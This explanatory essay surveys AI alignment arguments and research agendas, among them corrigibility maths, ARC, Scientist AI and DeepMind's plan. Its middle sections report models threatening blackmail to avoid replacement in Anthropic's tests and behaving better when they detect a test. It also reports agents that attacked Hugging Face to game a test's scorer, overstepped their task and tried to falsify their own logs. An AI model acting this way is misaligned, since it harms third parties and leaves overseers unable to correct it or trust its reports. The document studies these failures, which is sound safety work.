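
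### The case for expecting good goals

Goertzel rejects the first premise. He told Shapira that a superintelligence may well, with high probability, converge on a compassionate system of values "even if it starts off kind of nasty". He had tried to convince himself of this, he said, and hadn't quite managed to. He still called the orthogonality thesis dishonest and misleading. When Shapira argued that agents with different goals in a shared world may come into conflict, Goertzel called that a childish way to look at the universe.

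His position is stronger if it rests on which minds people's methods will actually produce, rather than on denying that a paperclip maximiser is possible. Systems that learn from human culture, work with people and reflect on what they are doing may rarely end up with goals like that. The orthogonality thesis does not refute this argument, because it claims only that such minds are possible.

A better answer is that agents have reason to protect their goals. An agent that starts off nasty and foresees that reflection will make it compassionate has a reason to stop reflecting or to lock its present goal in place. Goertzel's convergence would therefore have to happen before the agent could protect its goals, or in an agent too unsure of its goals to want to protect them. Humans are often unsure in this way, and Bostrom notes that they seem happy to let their values drift. He also allows that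 an agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate. Goertzel could be right about these kinds of agents, but designers would have to produce them, so the good outcome would depend on the designers' work.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that machines will want to take over. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. Humans have it because they descend from social animals that competed for rank, and the most intelligent people are not usually the keenest to rule. He says designers need not give machines this desire and can build limits into their objectives. The philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly thinks AI systems have short-sighted, pre-programmed objectives and no stake in their own continuation, whereas evolved creatures have goals tied to their own survival in every setting.

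LeCun is probably right about where the human desire to dominate came from, and his argument refutes the view that AI will seek power because people do. But the chess robot resists shutdown without any such desire. The reply to LeCun therefore depends on premises three and four, that people will build systems with long-term goals and that those goals will make resistance useful. His remark about limits leads back to the second premise, which concerns whether designers can state the right limits and instil them through training.

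Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral facts as it discovers mathematical ones, and act on them. Yudkowsky reasoned somewhat like this in 1997, but later changed his mind. The argument works only if moral facts exist, intelligence is enough to find them, and knowing them is enough to motivate an agent that had other goals.

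Bostrom answers that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if every fully rational agent would understand moral facts and act on them. A machine might plan brilliantly but lack a faculty that full rationality requires. A moral realist can respond that no such separate faculty exists, and that anything able to master physics, psychology and history would come to understand morality too. That may be true, but many people have known an act was wrong and done it anyway. Moral facts might also require something that humans would not welcome.

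The most practical argument is that today's AI assistants, which hundreds of millions of people use, mostly behave well. They usually try to help, and they refuse many harmful requests. The essayist Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, treats alignment as a process and thinks people understate the case for optimism. He points out that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent quickly, as they did with railways, cars and aeroplanes.

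The good behaviour of current AI assistants is evidence against the idea that training nearly always produces bad goals, and in 2012 few people would have predicted systems this capable and this obliging. But a system with the wrong final goal may also behave well while cooperation serves that goal. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that promotes human welfare because doing so yields more decimals of pi, until it reaches a situation where harming people would yield more. Observed good behaviour is reassuring about similar situations, but nobody has observed an assistant that could overpower its developers.

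### Anthropic's tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, researchers had a model manage email for a fictional firm and gave it a harmless goal, such as supporting American industry. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies made similar threats in about 80 per cent or more.

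The researchers designed the situation to encourage blackmail. They put the compromising fact next to the threat and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. They reported no such behaviour in real use. The high percentages therefore describe one contrived situation and are not estimates of how often AI blackmails anyone. The plot also resembles science fiction, and in a later interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions the theory that models learn from such stories how an AI is supposed to act.

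Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with about 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite if the model was only acting out a story. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random. Still, it suggests that models may behave better when they detect a test, in which case some safety tests make them look safer than they are.

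### The Hugging Face incident

A year later, AI agents attacked a real company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Mistakes in the test made many of their tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and some 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They gained unauthorised access and obtained private information.

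OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. The agents had already found a way to produce correct-looking answers within hours, but inferred from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

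The researchers inferred the motive largely from the reasoning agents wrote before acting. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, though Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were usually trying to deceive the scorer. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

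Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has badly misunderstood the incident. He told Mounk that the agents did not "break out". He considers it reasonable that OpenAI switched off its models' normal safety controls for the test, but calls it incompetent and negligent to have run them in a badly designed environment. He also objects to the image of a thousand conspirators, because the agents were copies of one program working on different problems. He thinks talk of the agents' intentions distracts from the company's responsibility for a faulty product. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called fears of machines rising up to wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense".

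Kaplan is right that the isolation failed and that OpenAI was responsible for it, and nearly right that there was one program. A single unreleased model accounted for most of the activity, and Greenblatt estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. But the weak environment only explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why hundreds of them attacked it when nobody had asked them to. And if the agents were copies of one program, they all shared any flaw in it, which makes cooperation in wrongdoing more likely.

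Hanania compares such incidents to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are unsafe. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the public versions would do the same. Kaplan notes that when Hugging Face tried to use OpenAI's software to investigate the attack, the software refused to help. Unlike a crash test, however, the attack harmed another company.

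The incident supports the second premise more clearly than any laboratory test has, because OpenAI intended the agents to use a particular skill on a particular target, but they pursued a passing score by other means. The kind of training failure responsible is less clear, and the investigation was not designed to identify it. Earlier training may have rewarded high scores however the agents obtained them, or it may have rewarded honest work and still produced a tendency to chase scores.

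It gives instrumental convergence narrower support. Some agents joined the attack to obtain login details or computing infrastructure that the group could share, and such resources are useful for many purposes. The evidence for self-preservation was weaker, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs, and risked failing their tasks, to collect information about the scorer for the others. Many of these agents had little to lose, since they believed they were already disqualified. Even so, their behaviour fits Boudry's view that AI systems have no stake in their own continuation. It also fits Bostrom's 2012 qualification that software which can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something continues to pursue the goal.

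The evidence has limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though the researchers said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions without disclosing it. The agents' written reasoning may not fully show what caused their actions. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from wanting to control the world.

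One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Kaplan thinks ordinary testing and product liability are the right response. Both would have OpenAI fix the faults before running such a test again. But better containment would not remove the agents' tendency to cheat, and a more capable model might find a gap its developers had missed.

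## Agendas that start from theory

Testing can find a fault in an AI system only if the fault appears while people can still fix it. Some researchers therefore want a design, or a way of understanding systems, that should still work once the system is far more intelligent than they are. They rely mostly on mathematics, partly because nobody has such a system to experiment on.

### MIRI's agent foundations

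MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published its agenda in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers and mentions plans to reprint the agenda in the anthology *The Technological Singularity*.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is a research agenda on how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. It addresses the risk that a superintelligence would by default have reason to take resources and resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that testing is enough, because a powerful search can find solutions that no tester imagined. In one experiment, a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular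 signal, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

They chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to AI. For example, a system with reason to deceive its programmers is a bad choice for designing a system that has no such reason.

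Soares and Fallenstein compare theoretical alignment research to early work on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an intelligent agent acting in the real world.

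Most existing theories treat the agent as separate from its environment, though a real machine is part of the world and can tamper with its own sensors. Standard decision theory also gives an odd result when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The two copies must make the same choice, yet an agent that considers only what its choice physically causes will betray. Probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI made progress on this last problem with logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer can run it in principle, but it is far too slow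 to use.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct, retrain or shut it down, and preferably helps them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem. An agent takes an action, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. The programmers have two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. U_N scores the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, which is why there is a button. U_S gives a high score for shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

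1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 10 per cent. The agent expects 90 points if it does nothing. If disabling the button lowers its score by only one point, it can get 99 that way, so it disables the button. Making shutdown worth 200 points creates the opposite problem, because the agent then expects 110 points if it does nothing and 200 if it can guarantee a press. An agent that could not reach the button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

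Setting both outcomes at 100 removes the conflict, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it unexpectedly wins a lottery, normal work becomes worth more than shutdown, and it again has a reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a method by Stuart Armstrong that recalculates the balance for every action. For a first action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

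where E means the expected score. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a) instead of U_S. Its expected score is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay even a tiny cost to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when told to, because f(a) depends only on the earlier action. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent can raise its score only through U_S.

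The requirement about other agents still fails. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that stops the machines when the shutdown button is pressed, or save a little effort by writing software that doesn't. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
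| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 90 | 1,101 |
| Corrected score after a press | 100 | 101 |

U_S penalises unstoppable machines heavily, but the correction cancels the whole penalty, so the agent chooses the unstoppable machines to gain one point, and would do the same for a thousandth of a point. Changing the numbers does not help. Read strictly, the fifth requirement is that the agent act as a pure maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button, which means it gives up nothing to keep its machines stoppable. Relaxing that requirement raises the question of how much the agent should give up. "Whatever it takes" is a poor answer, because the agent might then never stop checking that it could shut down, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

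The correction also makes the agent behave as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that a better way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they considered the problem with successors harder.

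They also considered simpler ideas. A penalty for deceiving the programmers gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty does not cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal helps only if the programmers correctly specify how it should resolve that uncertainty. For example, an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

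Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal. Such a system would have no reason to survive indefinitely, and if it acquired a dangerous ability, it might use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert its developers. Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI with this goal could manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

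All these results concern agents that maximise an explicit utility function, and developers do not build today's language models that way. The theorems therefore cannot predict whether a particular model will resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual framework to look nothing like theirs. But they showed that several natural ways to formalise "let us correct you" actually specify something else. Anyone who trains a model to be corrigible faces a similar problem, because they have to decide what to reward.

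### Trusting a successor

If AI systems design their successors, the safety of later systems depends on how well the first one reasons about its successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about a successor far more intelligent than itself, a problem they named after Vinge. The agent cannot work out its successor's every move in advance, just as a weak chess player cannot work out Deep Blue's, so it has to rely on more general reasons for trust.

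Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to create a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will do only what T proves to be safe, so if whatever T proves is true, everything the successor does will be safe. But the agent cannot rely on this argument, because T cannot prove that whatever T proves is true.

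The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and P any statement. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. A system that could prove this conditional for every P could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the conditional but does not prove P. Then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P, because this follows from the conditional and "P is false". But that is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, which Gödel showed it cannot prove. So T must prove P.

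An agent can get around the theorem by using a stronger system than its successor. An agent that uses a system T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true" can trust a successor that uses T alone, but not one that uses the enlarged system. With ten such layers it can approve ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before. A self-improving machine should instead become more capable. According to the forum post *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, the strongest of the other solutions lead to contradictions, and weaker ones allow an agent to procrastinate forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point can keep proving that its successor will make sure it gets pressed, so no generation ever presses it.

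Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) made partial progress in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. They built a principle of the form "if this is provable, it is true" into HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This required assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists.

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust one another. Soares and Fallenstein describe work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate, and therefore both cooperate. This argument assumes the programs have unlimited time to search for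 proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited resources.

People disagree about how much the Löbian obstacle matters. The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* denies that it is a real problem and offers a different account of how an agent's formal statements relate to what they mean. A critic replied that an agent using that account could still work through the original proofs and get stuck in the same place. A simpler objection is that people trust doctors and pilots without proving anything about them. Soares and Fallenstein agree that practical agents will mostly use uncertain reasoning, but they report that many of the same difficulties reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

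Löb's theorem does not rule out proofs of specific properties, such as a proof that a new program will never write to a certain file. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems should accept a change only if it comes with a proof, and argues that people could then prove things about the system as a whole. This is a promising way to preserve properties that people can state exactly, though they cannot yet state exactly what "safe" means.

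### MIRI turns to policy

As machine learning advanced, MIRI added a second agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, including how to specify the right objective and how to limit the damage if it is wrong.

Neither agenda produced a solution that MIRI trusted. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" about humanity solving alignment in time. MIRI was relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development, and its new priority was public communication and policy. Later that year, in a reply to a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team said the institute was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

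MIRI's change of strategy is evidence that the problems are difficult, because its researchers had worked on them for years. It does not show that the problems are insoluble, because MIRI's judgement depends on when it expects superintelligence as well as on the mathematics.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make an AI system report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. On such tasks, people can reward only what looks good to them, which risks misspecifying the reward.

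"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the security camera will show, and its owners choose a plan whose footage looks right. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and stick a photograph of it over the lens. The owners would see only a diamond on a screen, but the system's internal calculations may represent the theft, because it had to work out what would happen to predict the footage.

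The owners could train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would have to train it on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could do well on those cases either by translating the information in the system's internal state or by predicting what a person watching the footage would say. Both methods give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training favours neither, and they differ only when something has fooled the people. The same problem arises with the parcel robot, which could learn to aim for either the desk or the red door.

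ARC's researchers looked for a training method that would work in the worst case. One person would propose a method, and another would try to describe any coherent situation in which it failed. For example, the trainers could favour the simpler reporter, in the hope that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. But if the system thinks in concepts very unlike human ones, translation could be more complicated than imitation. ARC received 197 proposals in a contest in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

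The worst case may never arise, since real networks might learn concepts close enough to human ones that training produces a reporter that translates honestly. But people could not confirm this just by looking at the reporter's answers, because the cases that matter are those where they don't know the truth.

ARC then turned to formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. The network normally predicts footage of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If a new plan leads to the same prediction for a different reason, the explanation of the normal cases will no longer account for it, which warns the owners even if the footage looks perfect. A full proof of a large network's behaviour would be impossibly long, so in 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed using heuristic arguments instead. Such an argument starts from the assumption that the parts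 of a calculation are unrelated, and its estimate is revised whenever someone points out a connection.

This plan requires striking behaviour to have an explanation short enough to find. In February 2025 Neyman published a conjecture that makes part of this requirement precise. It concerns reversible circuits, such as one that turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million of that circuit's inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about a thousand matches. A circuit with no matches would be an incredible coincidence unless its structure prevented them. Neyman conjectured that every circuit with no matches, whatever its size, has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. The checker must also reject at least 99 per cent of random circuits, whatever explanation it is given.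 The conjecture is unproven, and if it is false, some networks may behave in remarkable ways that have no explanation short enough to write down.

During 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same computing power. This would be especially useful for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an explanation of the network might show that it is possible without a test that triggers it. By 2026 ARC's researchers had methods that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. However, these networks have not learned anything, and people need to understand learned behaviour.

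Progress on trained networks has been slower. In January 2026 ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that the largest network the team more or less fully understood, from a collection trained on simple tasks, had 32 parameters; today's leading models have many billions. The researchers had also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but had not fully understood it.

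### Scientist AI

In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" as an alternative to building a superintelligent agent. The system would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so if two theories fit the data equally well but disagreed about a new drug, the answer would reflect both. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

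A system without goals would avoid the dangers of instrumental convergence. The technical problem is to train a powerful predictor without accidentally training an agent. This is difficult because human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and the easiest way to predict an agent may be to imitate one. Bengio proposes, in part, that the system treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate whether the sentence is true.

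The main objection is that people want AI that does things, and a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably make a company rich, and carry out each answer. Bengio replies that Scientist AI could guard other systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability were too high. This gives companies a use for the predictor, but the agent may search for harmful actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. A cautious guard could block any action that is dangerous according to even one plausible theory, but it would stop many useful ones. The design also doesn't prevent a less careful developer from removing the guard.

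### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance below one in a million per year that a system running a power grid causes a national blackout. The aim is to replace confidence based on past tests, which may have missed a case, with a proof that others can check. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines.

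Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes the main objection in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Großmann points out that any such guarantee depends on the world model and the specification, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume. If the model leaves out a software fault shared by two power stations, for example, the grid can fail even when the proof is correct.

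Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact. It can cover a range of possibilities, and a monitor can switch control to a simpler, safer system when events fall outside that range. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* had earlier suggested proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling the whole environment. This is easier to achieve but guarantees less, because a system can act correctly on false information and still cause a disaster. The model-based approach therefore looks strongest for bounded jobs such as managing a power grid, where engineers already have good models. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant that advises millions of people, because the model would have to include how they respond.

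### What impossibility results prove

Some critics think that no agenda of this kind can fully succeed. In a November 2026 paper, Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is unsolvable even when defined, and that solving it would not be enough to make society safe. He objects in particular to the idea that people could solve alignment once and then safely keep developing AI.

His claim about solvability draws on several mathematical results. One is a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, the question of whether an action will cause harm is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. The basic idea comes from Turing, who proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given program will finish. A machine could run a program and do something harmful only if the program finishes.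 A method that could always tell whether such a machine will cause harm could therefore also tell whether any given program will finish.

The proof requires the procedure to handle every possible program, with no limit on memory or running time, and to always reach a correct answer. Designers can avoid these demands by choosing a program that is easy to analyse, limiting how long it runs, or using a checker that rejects anything it cannot prove safe. Programmers already do this. The Future of Life Institute's survey mentions seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code people have mathematically checked against a specification, although no method can check every possible kernel.

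Other results apply to finite systems. Großmann reports that Ayushi Agarwal proved in 2026 that checking a feed-forward neural network for a non-trivial alignment property over all its possible inputs is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, in which case the time needed grows very rapidly with the size of the network in the worst cases. Agarwal also showed that no finite number of observations can in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. These results concern arbitrary networks, and Großmann accepts that particular systems may be easier to check. ARC hopes to exploit this by building an explanation of a network during training, instead of searching for one afterwards.

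The theorems show that no universal test can certify every system that developers might produce. This is a serious problem for a company that trains a huge network first and asks for a guarantee afterwards, which is roughly what companies do now. But the theorems do not rule out building an aligned system and proving enough about it, so "not solvable" is too strong a summary of the mathematics. Großmann also gives practical reasons for doubt. A system that fails once in a billion requests and handles ten billion a day will fail about ten times a day, and one failure could spread if AI systems copy themselves or learn from one another.

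His other two claims are not theorems. Human values conflict and change, and AI may change them too, so he doubts that "aligned with human values" describes a fixed target. That is a good reason to be wary of proofs about values, but it matters less for corrigibility, which requires only that people can still correct the system when they change their minds.

Großmann supports his claim that alignment would not be enough by citing experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, by Shen and colleagues, organisations made up of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, even though developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same written principles. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies are still relevant to the theoretical agendas,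 most of which analyse one agent and its operators. For example, a proof about any one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had to cover what it did after reading messages from the others.

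## Agendas that start from today's models

The large AI companies mostly start from the systems they already have. They train a model, look for misbehavior, fix what they find, and expect the methods to work on the next model. Google DeepMind published the fullest statement of this approach, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues), in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues accept that more theoretical work could give stronger guarantees, but they doubt it will be ready in time. They want methods that a company could add to its existing training process at short notice.

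### Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues plan for AI that performs at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the severe harms it might cause into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A national power cut could belong to any of the four. It is misuse if a hacker tells an AI system to attack the grid, and misalignment if the system running the grid knowingly causes the cut against its developer's wishes. It is a mistake if the system overloads a line without knowing the line needs repair, and a structural risk if competing electricity firms all let their AI systems reduce reserves to save money, so that no single firm or system is at fault.

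The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms and institutions that a single developer cannot supply. They define misalignment broadly, counting a system as knowingly causing harm even if training has made it sincerely believe that the harmful act is good.

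They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the right goals. Developers find a reliable way to judge the model's work, use those judgements to train it, and search for unusual situations in which the model might not behave as trained. The second, often called AI control, assumes the first has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, so they limit what it can access, log what it does and monitor it.

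Shah and colleagues call their plan a roadmap with many unsolved problems. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so the plan does not cover the machines that most singularity forecasts are about.

Their assumptions about how AGI will arrive are explicit, and singularity forecasters share most of them.

| Assumption | What it means for the plan | Forecasters who share it | Forecasters who differ |
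|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods of building AI will continue | Work on those methods | Kokotajlo | Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from copying the brain |
| Human ability is not a ceiling | People will need AI's help to supervise AI | Good, Vinge, Kurzweil | None of these |
| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Have safeguards ready at short notice | Kurzweil, Kokotajlo | Erdil thinks it less likely |
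| Automated research may speed up progress | Safety work must speed up too | Good, Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo | Kurzweil expects steadier growth over decades |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Test each model and prepare for the next few | Kurzweil | Good and Vinge expected a sharp break |

Shah and colleagues cite Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test and note that Metaculus forecasters raised the probability of a machine passing his version from 26 per cent in May 2020 to 80 per cent in October 2024. They also take seriously the "software-only singularity" that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. The most reliable estimate they found of the returns to research effort came from computer chess and was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1 for acceleration, but too close to rule it out.

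### Training on a written specification

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) divides alignment into two parts. "Goal alignment" means that a system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. "Value alignment" means that it holds to a set of principles and applies them sensibly, even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to get a program through its tests by Friday. An agent with goal alignment understands that the manager wants the program to work and tries to make it work, but it might still break into a supplier's computers if that were the quickest way to get a missing file. An agent with value alignment would not, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, since understanding a goal often means working out the values behind it. He thinks value alignment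 matters more in the long term.

Companies train for both partly by using a written document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a model spec. The model attempts many tasks, and usually a second AI grades each attempt by how well it fits the document. Training then reinforces the behavior that earned high grades. Because an AI does the grading, the company can train on far more cases than its staff could read.

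Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a related method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 sets of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The improvement in ordinary use may therefore be smaller.

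Pachocki considers such training very effective in the average case but brittle, because it relies on the graders covering enough situations and on the model generalising correctly to the rest. He gives the example of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They did not try to manipulate people, but they failed to extend the spirit of that boundary to other boundaries and broke into computers outside their task.

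Another approach is to add examples of good behaviour to the text from which a model first learns language, or to steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it learned from that text. According to Pachocki, this fails when the company then trains the model hard on very difficult goals. The model may still produce well-meaning thoughts but distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal, as people do when they rationalise. He thinks another company's model probably did this in recent cybersecurity incidents.

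More capable models are given harder goals and encounter situations further from their training, so both problems could get worse. But Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, although his essay gives no figures.

### Debate

Grading works only if the grader can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides which is right, and training rewards the winner.

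Suppose an AI system reads a company's accounts, which contain 10,000 entries, and reports a profit of £2 million. The judge has time to check only one entry. One copy of the system defends the report and another attacks it. The attacker claims that the report leaves out a cost. The defender divides the accounts into ten categories and gives a total for each, and the attacker disputes the total for property. The defender divides property into ten sites, and the attacker disputes the warehouse in Leeds. After two more rounds, they reach a single entry, which the attacker says is a rent payment of £3 million that the report omitted. The judge looks it up and finds the payment. The company lost £1 million, so the attacker wins.

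Each round cuts the disputed material to a tenth, so four rounds are enough for 10,000 entries and eight would be enough for 100 million. Debate might therefore let a person supervise work too large to read. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the original proof that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

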